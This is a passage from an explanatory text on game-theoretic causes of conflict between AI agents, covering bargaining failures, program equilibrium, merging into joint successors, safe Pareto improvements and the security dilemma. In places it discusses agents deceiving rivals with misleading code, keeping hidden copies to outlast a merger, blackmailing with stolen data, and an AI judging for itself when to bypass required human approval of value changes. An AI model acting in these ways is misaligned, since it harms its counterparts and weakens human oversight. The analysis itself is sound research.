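If the fees stay the same, the range becomes a smaller share of the prize as the stakes rise. For a claim worth $1 million, it would be only 2.5%.

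Fearon's result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side likes to gamble. If both agents instead valued a share at its square, half the prize would be worth only a quarter of the whole to them. A would insist on at least 0.71 of the prize and B on at least 0.5, so no division would satisfy both. Even so, Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that both would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the fight and none of its costs to fighting.

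### Private information

Private information is what one agent knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. It can lead to a fight because an agent that doesn't know how much the other will accept has to choose between a smaller demand that is more likely to be accepted and a larger one that risks a fight.

Suppose A makes a single demand, which B can accept or fight. A doesn't know B's cost of fighting. It is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, so the average is still 0.15. B will accept a demand of up to 0.65 if its cost is low and up to 0.85 if its cost is high.

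| A's demand | If B's cost is low | If B's cost is high | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.85 | B fights, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.85 | 0.675 |

A does better on average by demanding 0.85, although this leads to a fight half the time. When they do fight, both agents end up worse off than if A had demanded, say, 0.6, but A could not have known that B's cost was low. If fighting cost A more than 0.15, A would make the safe demand instead. Fearon proves more generally that if the demanding side's own costs are low enough, its best demand carries some risk of war.

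A can't learn B's cost of fighting by asking, because a high-cost B has a reason to understate it. A high-cost B gets 0.15 if A demands 0.85 and 0.35 if A demands 0.65, so it would gain 0.2 by persuading A that its cost was low. A knows this and ignores whatever B says. In Fearon's model, a costless announcement changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least if A doesn't choose its demands at random.

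In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to bluff. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia could make its threats more believable by mobilising troops, which a bluffer would be less willing to do, but mobilising also made war more likely.

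The same problem arises when one side doesn't know how strong the other is. In an example from *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009), A wins a fight three quarters of the time if it is strong and one quarter of the time if it is weak, and B thinks the two equally likely. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting whether or not it wins, and B makes the offer. A fight is worth 0.65 to a strong A, so B must offer that much to be sure of peace, which leaves B with 0.35. If B offers 0.15 instead, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.85, while a strong A fights and B gets 0.15 on average. The low offer therefore gives B an average of 0.5, which is more than 0.35, so B makes it even though it leads to a fight if A is strong.

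If A could prove its strength, A and B would not need to fight. Jackson and Morelli argue that agents who can prove their strength should end up revealing it. The strongest would do so to get better terms. B would then assume that the rest were weaker, so the next strongest would prove their strength too, and so on until only the weakest were left, with nothing to gain from proving theirs.

But an agent can lose an advantage by proving that it has one. Suppose A has found a security flaw in B's software that raises A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6. B doesn't know about the flaw, so it will let A have at most 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. A can get 0.5 by fighting, so it won't accept less. If A shows B the flaw, B will fix it and A's chance will fall back to 0.3. So A keeps the flaw secret, and they fight.

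Fearon describes a similar situation before the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew more than Russia about how the Japanese army had improved, but Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about it, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped Russia defeat Japan.

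Still, Fearon doubts that secrets about strength explain many wars. If they did, leaders should often have concluded from an opponent's stubbornness that it was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knows of no clear case of this, though leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. People may instead misjudge strength, and it is unclear whether AI agents would do better.

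Private information is a poor explanation for long wars, because fighting shows each side how strong the other is. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* reports that a quarter of civil wars last a decade or more and a tenth last more than 25 years. By then the two sides know each other well. Powell adds that in models like Fearon's, a side that knows exactly what its opponent would accept always prefers conceding that much to fighting. But Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted.

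### Shifting power

Agents that know everything about each other may still fight if one is about to become stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which agents fail to settle because at least one of them could not be trusted to keep the agreement later.

In a two-period version of Fearon's model, A and B bargain over a prize of 1 in each period. If they fight in the first period, the winner keeps both prizes. A's chance of winning is p₁ = 0.8 in the first period but only p₂ = 0.4 in the second, perhaps because B's developer is about to release a much better model. B, the rising side, makes the offers. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.15, as before.

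In the second period, A could get 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 by fighting, so B will offer 0.3 and no more. In the first period, A gets 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 on average if it fights. If it doesn't, B can give it at most the whole first prize, which with the later 0.3 makes 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so A attacks.

In general, if c is A's cost of fighting, A attacks when

2p₁ − c > 1 + p₂ − c.

The cost appears on both sides and cancels, because it also lowers the offer that A will accept in the second period. This leaves

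2p₁ − p₂ > 1.

The left-hand side is the share of the first prize that B would have to give A to prevent an attack. Here it is 1.2, and B has only 1 to give. If A's chance fell only to 0.7, the share would be 0.9, and B could give A enough to prevent the attack.

Both agents would do better than fighting if A got 0.8 of the prize in each period. A would then have 1.6 and B 0.4, while the fight gives them 1.5 and 0.25 on average. But in the second period B could offer 0.3 instead of the promised 0.8, and A could do no better than accept. Both agents know this from the start, and B cannot bind itself to the agreement, although it would like to.

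Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it expects bad terms in a later peace, not because it expects to be attacked later. This can happen even when neither side is greedy or misinformed. Fearon suggests that German leaders risked war in 1914 partly because they feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. No one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint.

The cost of fighting cancels only if it is incurred once and is not too large. If fighting cost A more than 0.4, A would get nothing in the second period, and if it cost more than 0.6, A would not attack at all. The result also changes if fighting damages the prizes. If a fight destroys a fifth of every prize still to come, attacking is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28 to A and waiting is worth 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.32, so A waits.

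In Powell's 2006 model, new prizes keep coming and fighting destroys a fraction d of them forever. If the agents are patient enough, they fight when one side's chance of winning drops by more than d/(1 − d). If fighting destroys a fifth, the threshold is 0.25, so the drop from 0.8 to 0.4 would cause a fight here, though it didn't in the two-period case. B can still give up only one whole prize before the balance changes, which is little compensation for a permanently smaller share.

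A concession can shift power between the two sides. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. According to Powell, another of Fearon's models shows that this problem arises only when a small concession shifts power suddenly. If each concession changes the balance slightly, the sides can keep making small adjustments without fighting. AI agents may often face sudden shifts, since an agent that hands over an administrator's password gives up control of a whole system at once.

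Powell has some doubts about how common such large shifts are, because a country that is falling behind can spend more on weapons, which should make the shift smaller. This seems less reassuring for AI agents, because one side may get a much more capable model overnight and the other may have no way to match it. AI Safety Book's *Conflict*, part of an online textbook, lists power shifts among the factors that might lead AI agents to fight, along with information problems and prizes that the sides can't divide. But Powell's model also assumes that the winner of a fight controls later prizes, which is true of few disputes between shopping agents.

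### Incompatible commitments

The ability to make binding promises would have helped in the cases so far, but it can also cause a fight if each agent binds itself to a demand and the two demands can't both be met.

In the single-prize example, both agents prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 to fighting. Suppose that without commitments they would settle in the middle, at 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. If A instead binds itself to accept no less than 0.7, B will give in, because 0.3 is better than the 0.25 it would get by fighting. B could likewise bind itself to accept no less than 0.45, leaving A with 0.55. But if both bind themselves at the same time, their demands add up to 1.15 and they fight.

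| | B stays flexible | B commits to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| **A commits to 0.7** | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.25 |

This is a game of chicken in which an agent insists by committing. If neither can see what the other is doing, there is an equilibrium in which each commits with probability 0.6 and they fight 36% of the time. On average A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.33, so both do worse than if neither could commit.

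In this example, the agents clash because each chooses its commitment without knowing the other's. Neither has a secret about its strength, and neither breaks a promise. Jackson and Morelli trace the idea to work by John Nash and Thomas Schelling, among others. They note that such clashes can occur when the players are uncertain whether a commitment is binding.

AI agents could easily get into this position. Two owners might each tell their agent never to accept less than a certain share, and then be unavailable to change the instruction. The owners needn't be greedy. If A's owner thinks that shares should reflect the chances of winning and B's owner thinks that equal shares are fair, A will insist on 0.6 and B on 0.5. Commitments that depend on what the other agent has committed to might prevent such clashes, but the agents would need some way to read each other's conditions.

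### Are there any other causes?

Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* sorts these causes into a taxonomy. The center is a research group, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It defines costly conflict as any outcome that is worse for all the agents than some other outcome. Its taxonomy has three causes:

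- Private information that an agent has reason to hide or can't disclose.
- Inability to commit to a peaceful settlement.
- Miscoordination, in which a peaceful equilibrium exists but the agents don't both play their part in it. Incompatible commitments belong here.

It treats conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite, separately, because an agent that enjoys the fight may not find it costly. The center claims that the taxonomy is complete for expected-utility maximisers, apart from "a few implausible edge cases." An expected-utility maximiser always chooses the action with the highest average payoff, given its beliefs.

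Not everyone would count miscoordination as a cause of conflict. Fearon thinks that states stuck in a bad equilibrium of a stag hunt could escape by talking, and Powell considers a bad equilibrium a weak explanation of war unless we know why the agents would choose it. These objections make sense for the stag hunt, where both players prefer the same equilibrium. They are much less convincing for incompatible commitments, where A prefers one efficient equilibrium and B prefers another, because talking doesn't settle which of them should give in.

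Other lists of causes are longer, so we can test the taxonomy by checking whether their extra causes fit. The lecture *The Causes of War* adds indivisible prizes and the "costs of peace." Powell argues that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem, because both sides would prefer a lottery to fighting if they could trust the loser to accept the result.

The costs of peace can be put in the same class. Suppose guarding against B costs A 0.1 a month, while an attack that is certain to succeed would cost 0.5 once. After five months, guarding would have cost A as much as the attack. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Both sides could have saved money by disarming, but neither could rely on the other to do it.

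Jackson and Morelli add bargaining among several parties as a cause of conflict. Suppose three agents want a prize of 1, and any two can take it from the third. If they agree on a third each, two of them can break away and take half each. The one left out can then offer one of these two 0.6 and keep 0.4. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by making a new deal. A binding contract between any two would end the bargaining, so this is also a commitment problem, but classing it as one doesn't help us predict which two will sign.

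An AI agent's interests can differ from its user's, just as a leader's can differ from their citizens'. An agent might prefer a lawsuit to a settlement because its developer trained it to win cases, even if both users lose money. If neither agent minds the lawsuit, it isn't costly by the agents' own payoffs, so a taxonomy of costly conflict doesn't have to explain it, though the users would still want an explanation.

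The best candidate for a missing cause is a disagreement that doesn't come from private information. Two agents that maximise expected utility can see the same evidence and still disagree if they started with different beliefs. In one of Fearon's examples, two sides can divide $100 or fight for it at a cost of $20 each. If each is sure that it would win, each values the fight at $80, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon attributes such a disagreement to private information because he follows the usual assumption that rational agents with the same information reach the same beliefs.

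Jackson and Morelli list inconsistent beliefs separately from ordinary private information. AI agents could easily disagree in this way, because different companies train their models on different data. A low-stakes test like the wrestlers' practice bout could settle the disagreement, but the agents may not agree on what counts as fair.

The center's definition also includes accidents. Suppose two delivery drones take a shortcut, knowing they have a one-in-a-million chance of colliding. If they collide, both would have preferred another outcome, but neither made a mistake or broke a promise. We can exclude such cases by counting only deliberate fights.

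The taxonomy covers most of the causes on other lists if we assume that agents with the same evidence have the same beliefs. Real LLM agents are not expected-utility maximisers, and they can also fight because they misread a message or plan badly. The models that emptied their shared energy reserve may have done so because of mistakes like these.

### Would very capable agents still fight?

Foreseeing the losses from fighting isn't enough to prevent any of the fights in the examples above, even if the agents are very capable. When A demands 0.85, it knows there is a 50% chance of a fight. In the two-period model, both agents foresee the entire problem, and A attacks because of what it foresees. The bargaining range does give such agents a reason to settle, and they might find deals that people would miss.

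The ability to prove private information and make binding promises would remove many causes of conflict. Very capable agents might well develop this ability, but the Center on Long-Term Risk gives several reasons why they might not have it in time.

One reason is competitive pressure early on, when several powerful AI systems are developing quickly. An agent that stops to build a system for checking promises may fall behind its rivals. Letting others inspect it may also expose its weaknesses, just as A would lose out by revealing the security flaw. So each agent may put off cooperating until it feels safe, and by then a fight may have started.

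Agents may also fight because they develop the ability to do damage before the ability to make trustworthy agreements. Something like this happened after 1945, when the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not. Jackson and Morelli describe how American officials under Truman and Eisenhower debated a preventive war. The United States did not attack, so this order of development doesn't make war inevitable. Perhaps it held back because many thought an attack would be undemocratic, or because the expected danger wasn't great enough.

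Greater destructive ability can make agents more careful. In the example where A doesn't know how much damage fighting would do to B, A stops making the risky demand once the damage to itself would exceed 0.15. In the two-period model, A stops attacking once the damage is above 0.6. This gives the optimistic view some support, but only if both sides would suffer. An agent that could disable its rival before it could respond would suffer little damage, however much it inflicted.

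The center's remaining reason is that some facts may be too hard to verify. An agent could show a rival its entire program, but the rival may not be able to work out what the program would do in a new situation. The rival also can't be sure that the agent isn't running a different program somewhere else. More capable agents will be better at inspecting others but also more complicated to inspect, so verification may not get easier as capability grows.

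Perfect verification doesn't prevent incompatible commitments if the agents commit before they check. In the example, both agents knew each other's exact strength and could make fully binding commitments, but they still fought 36% of the time. Faster agents might make this worse, because each would have more reason to commit first.

The optimistic view is therefore more convincing for agents that have had time to develop ways of checking and enforcing agreements than for new and powerful systems in a race with each other. The center's reasons show why capable agents could fight, but not how likely they are to do so. Ordinary trading agents may be in a better position than far more capable ones, because a marketplace can already enforce their deals by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrive.

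## Binding agreements between AI agents

AI agents may have more ways than states to make their promises credible. Nobody can inspect a government's intentions, and no court can force it to keep a treaty. An AI agent could show the other side its code, let it inspect a copy, or join with it to build a successor that serves both. In principle, these methods could deal with private information and commitment problems, but only if each agent can check what code the other is actually running.

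### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Instead of choosing a move, each submits a program, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. Both agents submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two programs have the same text, so they cooperate and each agent gets 3. If A submits a program with any other text, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither agent gains by changing only its own program, so the pair is an equilibrium. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed this solution in 2004 and called it program equilibrium, as Oesterheld (2018) recounts in *Robust program equilibrium*. Cooperation in a repeated game depends on the threat of later retaliation, but here the punishment comes in the same round,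 so the method works even for agents that will never meet again.

An agreement in which each program cooperates only if the other's text is identical to its own is very fragile. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, that one extra space is enough to break it. Rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise, cooperate" also breaks it, even though the meaning is the same. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment, which doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. A looser test of the text is easy to cheat. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words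 but defected anyway.

A better program would respond to what the other program does, however its author wrote it. One candidate, FairBot, looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots might seem bound to get stuck, since each needs a proof about the other. A result in mathematical logic, Löb's theorem, gets them out. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. The argument goes like this:

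1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates. Each would then cooperate, and P would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the source code alone, so the formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out this argument for a FairBot that meets its own copy, but the argument still holds if the copy has extra spaces or comments. FairBot is also hard to exploit. If the other program defects, no proof of its cooperation exists (assuming that the system proves only true statements), so FairBot defects too. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends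 Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources. A bigger obstacle is that such proofs are far harder to produce for a large language model than for ten lines of code.

Oesterheld's own fix uses simulation instead of proof. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Two such programs would simulate each other forever if ε were zero, but when ε is 0.01, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average and both programs cooperate. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 in 1% of cases and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.04, compared with the 3 it could get by cooperating. A program that looks for proofs and one that simulates can also cooperate with each other.

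### What conditional commitments can achieve

Programs that read other programs are one kind of conditional commitment. Contracts are another, since each party binds itself only if the other does. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem* that such conditions can be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices fits both adverts. The paper avoids this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action.

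In one example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does. If both hire one, they reach a cooperative settlement.

Their general theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of moves. With a rich enough set of conditional commitments, the players can reach, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. Commitment is voluntary, and one round is enough to reach all the payoffs that the folk theorem allows in repeated games.

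Agents may need to draw lots as part of a binding agreement. Suppose agents A and B can each fight or give way. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, they get nothing. Drawing lots to decide who gives way gets each agent 5 on average. They can do this without a trusted third party by each secretly picking heads or tails, with A fighting if the picks match and B fighting if they don't. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't change the odds.

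Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this one allows too many outcomes, including very unequal ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, A could submit a program that cooperates 40% of the time if B's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. B would do best to submit a program that always cooperates, which would give A an average of 4.2 and B 1.2, because B would get at most 1 with any other program. Conditional commitments can also harm outsiders. Kalai and colleagues note that when every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, all of them may do best by charging what a monopolist would.

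### Proving strength without losing it

An agent may be unable to prove its strength without losing it. In an earlier example, A and B fought because A couldn't show B the security flaw it had found without B fixing it.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that can also make disclosure conditional. A could commit to reveal the flaw only to a program that is bound to give A 0.6 of the prize after confirming that the flaw is real, whatever B repairs afterwards. B loses nothing by submitting such a program, because it gives up that share only if the flaw is real. A then gets 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it would average in a fight, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.25.

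In the paper's example, inspectors who came to measure a country's army would also discover its weak point, and its rival could then make a sneak attack. A strong country therefore refuses inspection, even though it could prove its strength, and the two go to war. With conditional disclosure, it can admit inspectors from a rival that has already bound itself not to attack.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided each agent gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it and kept their own information secret. In earlier work without verifiable disclosure, the outcome also had to leave no agent with a reason to lie about what it knew, and in some settings no efficient outcome meets this condition.

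One proposal for putting binding agreements into practice is for each agent to place a copy of itself in a sealed computer, where the copies can read each other's code completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the computer deletes its contents. No mediator has to judge the deal, though both agents must still trust whoever built the computer.

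An agent must also show that the code it has shared is the code that controls its behaviour. Agents trained by different companies may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no human institution or AI system had the abilities in their model. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) likewise says that full transparency is often unrealistic and examines what agents can achieve with less.

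### Language models that read code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can understand such programs. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and still 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Reasoning step by step helped a lot, raising Mistral Small's accuracy from 40% to 80%. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

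For a single prisoner's dilemma, 88% could be accurate enough. Suppose A cooperates only if it judges B's program to be cooperative. B then averages 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 if its program cooperates and 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48 if it defects. Cooperating is better for B as long as A judges correctly more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the time. But nobody wrote the 239 strategies to fool a language model. An agent that deliberately wrote misleading code might succeed far more than 12% of the time.

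In the second part of the study, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other in ten consecutive matches of ten rounds each. After each match, they could see the opponent's code and rewrite their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coloured coins on a grid and a player loses two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

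The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. In a simulated population where higher-scoring types spread, the plain payoff maximisers took over completely in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

These results only weakly support program equilibrium. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and relied on variants of tit-for-tat, so repetition may explain the cooperation just as well as readable code does. However, the setup suggests a practical way to avoid reading a language model's billions of parameters, which is for the model to delegate the decision to a short program that both sides can read. The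 other side then only needs assurance that the program alone controls the move.

### Building a joint successor

Two agents could also merge through a "values handshake", in which they replace themselves with a single successor that pursues both of their goals, weighted by each agent's bargaining power.

Suppose A and B have access to 100 servers, 50 each of types X and Y. An X server is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and a Y server is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. A fight would destroy a fifth of the servers of each type, and the winner would take the rest. A would win with probability 0.6. All 100 servers would be worth 200 to either agent, so A averages 0.6 × 0.8 × 200 = 96 from a fight and B averages 64.

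Now suppose they build a successor that maximises 0.6 × (A's payoff) + 0.4 × (B's payoff). Each X server adds 1.8 to this sum if it works for A and 0.4 if it works for B, so all the X servers go to A. Each Y server adds 0.6 if it works for A and 1.2 if it works for B, so all the Y servers go to B.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 96 | 64 |
| Divide each type of server 60:40 | 120 | 80 |
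| Joint successor | 150 | 150 |

A and B could get the same 150 each by trading servers, so merging is better only if it makes their agreement easier to enforce. *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, argues that traders must keep watching each other, while merging agents need to check only once, when they build the successor. Checking a new machine during construction also seems easier than verifying what an existing AI is running. A merger could also solve the problem of shifting power. In the earlier two-period example, A attacked because B would have become stronger and offered it only 0.3 of the second prize. A successor that controlled both prizes could give A 0.8 of each, and B could not break the deal later.

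Setting each agent's weight equal to its chance of winning doesn't always work. If A's chance of winning were 0.8 and the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, a Y server would add 0.8 to the weighted sum when it worked for A and 0.6 when it worked for B. A would get every server and B would get nothing. B would refuse to merge, because it could average 32 by fighting. Any weight for A between 0.25 and 0.75 gives each agent 150. The agents should therefore bargain over what each will get and then choose weights that produce it.

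### When the two agents hold different beliefs

A fixed weighted sum also fails when the agents disagree about the facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, perhaps rival nations, that might build one machine together instead of racing to build two. If each knows what the other believes, and they still disagree, an efficient machine has to do two things. It must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs. It must also shift its priorities over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Each party's new weight is proportional to

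old weight × the probability that this party gave to the observations.

For example, suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and B thinks there is a 30% chance. They start with equal weights, and the machine will award a prize worth 1 after seeing the weather. If it rains, A's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's to 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so A now has 75% of the weight and gets the prize. If it stays dry, the figures are 0.05 and 0.35, and B gets the prize. Beforehand, A thinks it has a 90% chance of the prize and B thinks it has a 70% chance, so both prefer this to tossing a coin.

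The arrangement is in effect a bet. If A and B repeated their forecasts for ten separate days and it rained on all of them, A's weight would end up about 59,000 times B's. An agent with inaccurate beliefs could therefore give up nearly all its influence while expecting to gain. It would then want to back out, so the machine has to be one that neither party can alter. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later version of the work, proves that a policy is efficient if and only if it follows this rule for some starting weights.

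### Would agents trust a merger?

Optimists argue that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war. If they can agree on who would probably win, they can merge on terms that reflect those odds instead of fighting. Sceptics reply that an agent can show others one program while running another, and that an agent clever enough to prove its honesty may also be able to forge the proof.

The best answer to the sceptics is a procedure that doesn't rely on the agents showing each other their code. The agents agree on a design for a joint successor, build it at a site that both can watch, transfer their resources to it bit by bit, and then shut themselves down. Neither has to know anything about the other's program, because both can see what they are building. But each still has to know that the other has handed over everything. An agent that kept a hidden copy of itself and a few servers could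 wait until its rival had shut down. The procedure therefore seems more promising for agents whose assets are easy to count, such as large data centres, than for agents that can copy themselves unnoticed.

Sceptics also worry that agents would have a reason to build weapons before merging if each agent's weight in the merger depended on how much damage it could do. Optimists respond that both sides would foresee the arms race and settle on its expected result without running it. That requires them to agree on who would have won, which is difficult if each has secrets. Conditional disclosure might help, but it requires the same ability to verify commitments that the sceptics doubt.

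Some optimists call agents "rational" only if they find a way to serve their common interest. Rational agents then avoid war by definition, but we still don't know whether any actual agents will be rational in this sense.

### Making failed bargains less costly

Agents that can make binding agreements may still disagree about which one to make. In the game of chicken, if A and B each expect the other to yield, each expects a payoff of 5, and no agreement can give 5 to both. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) looks for agreements that avoid this problem. A safe Pareto improvement changes the game so that every player does at least as well as it would have in the original game, however that game would have gone.

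In one example, two countries want the same desert for its oil. Each sends a representative, who can come with or without an army and can demand the desert or yield it. If only one side is armed, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so arming is better whatever the other side does. If both sides are armed or both are unarmed, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Both demand | One demands, the other yields | Both yield |
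|---|---|---|---|
| **Both armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Both unarmed** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

By default, both countries' representatives bring armies, and if both demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each country. Suppose the countries instead tell their representatives to come unarmed, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3 to each. The representatives face the same payoffs for demanding and yielding as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have fought, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. The countries don't have to agree on who should get the desert or guess what their representatives will do. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, because otherwise either country could get 5 by sending an army against an unarmed representative.

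The representatives must act as if a clash were worth −3. If they used the true payoffs, demanding would always be better than yielding, so both would demand and each would get 1. A country that would have got 2 without the agreement would then be worse off.

The method assumes that the representatives play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. That is reasonable for a program that chooses based only on payoffs, but it may be wrong for current language models, whose choices can change a lot when the same game is presented with a different story.

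Sometimes no safe Pareto improvement exists, because the original game has no harmless outcome to replace the conflict. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that letting the players pay each other makes these improvements much more common in randomly generated games. If the players can also make outcome-dependent deals with outsiders, an improvement exists in nearly every game whose total payoff can vary.

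The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two arrangements that might suit AI agents. In one, the agents bargain as they would have anyway, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the other, an agent gives its successor a surrogate goal, something harmless that the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal. Anyone threatening the successor would then have more reason to target the surrogate goal, and little of real value is lost if they carry out the threat.

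Both versions could encourage recklessness. An agent that expects only a simulated war may demand more than it would otherwise risk. Its partner would then be better off refusing the arrangement. The center therefore looks for ways an agent could prove that its demands don't depend on whether its partner takes part. How to do this, and how two agents would choose between different safe improvements, are still open questions.

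### How commitment can make conflict worse

Everything that makes a promise believable also makes a threat believable. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits Thomas Schelling's 1950s work on bargaining with the idea that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat.

In the earlier example, an agent has stolen a company's data and demands $1,000. Suppose leaking the data would cost the company $5,000, but would also cost the thief $200 by raising the risk of being caught. The company can refuse, because the thief would only lose by leaking the data afterwards. Now suppose the thief hands the data to a program that publishes it unless the payment arrives, and shows the company the code. Refusing now costs the company $5,000, so it pays.

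The company could protect itself by committing never to pay blackmailers, as long as the thief learns of this before setting up the program. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, the data leaks, the company loses $5,000, and the thief loses $200.

Agents can get into the same trouble without blackmail if they bind themselves to incompatible demands, as in the earlier example. Readable code might even encourage this by making aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive, as *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out.

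A hasty commitment can also rule out a better one later. The center expects capable AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements, but it worries that early AIs or their developers will block them by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against misalignment. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit the damage. The center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human. This exception carries its own risk, because the AI would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied.

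## How fear of attack leads to escalation

Two agents that want nothing from each other can still end up fighting if each fears that the other will strike first. Escalation, a step-by-step rise in the severity of hostile actions, can begin with measures that both agents take only to protect themselves.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the term "security dilemma" for situations in which many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. Window bars protect a house without endangering the neighbours. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

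AI agents could face the same problem. Suppose A and B work on the same network, and A scans B's systems for security holes to learn what an intruder could do from there. A real intruder would begin with the same scan, so B cuts off A's access to a shared database. This is a sensible precaution, but an attacker might do it too.

The payoffs might look like this.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
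| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, because each agent does best if both hold back. Let q be the probability that B will attack, as A estimates it. On average, A earns 4(1 − q) by holding back and 3(1 − q) + q by attacking, so holding back is better as long as q is below 50%.

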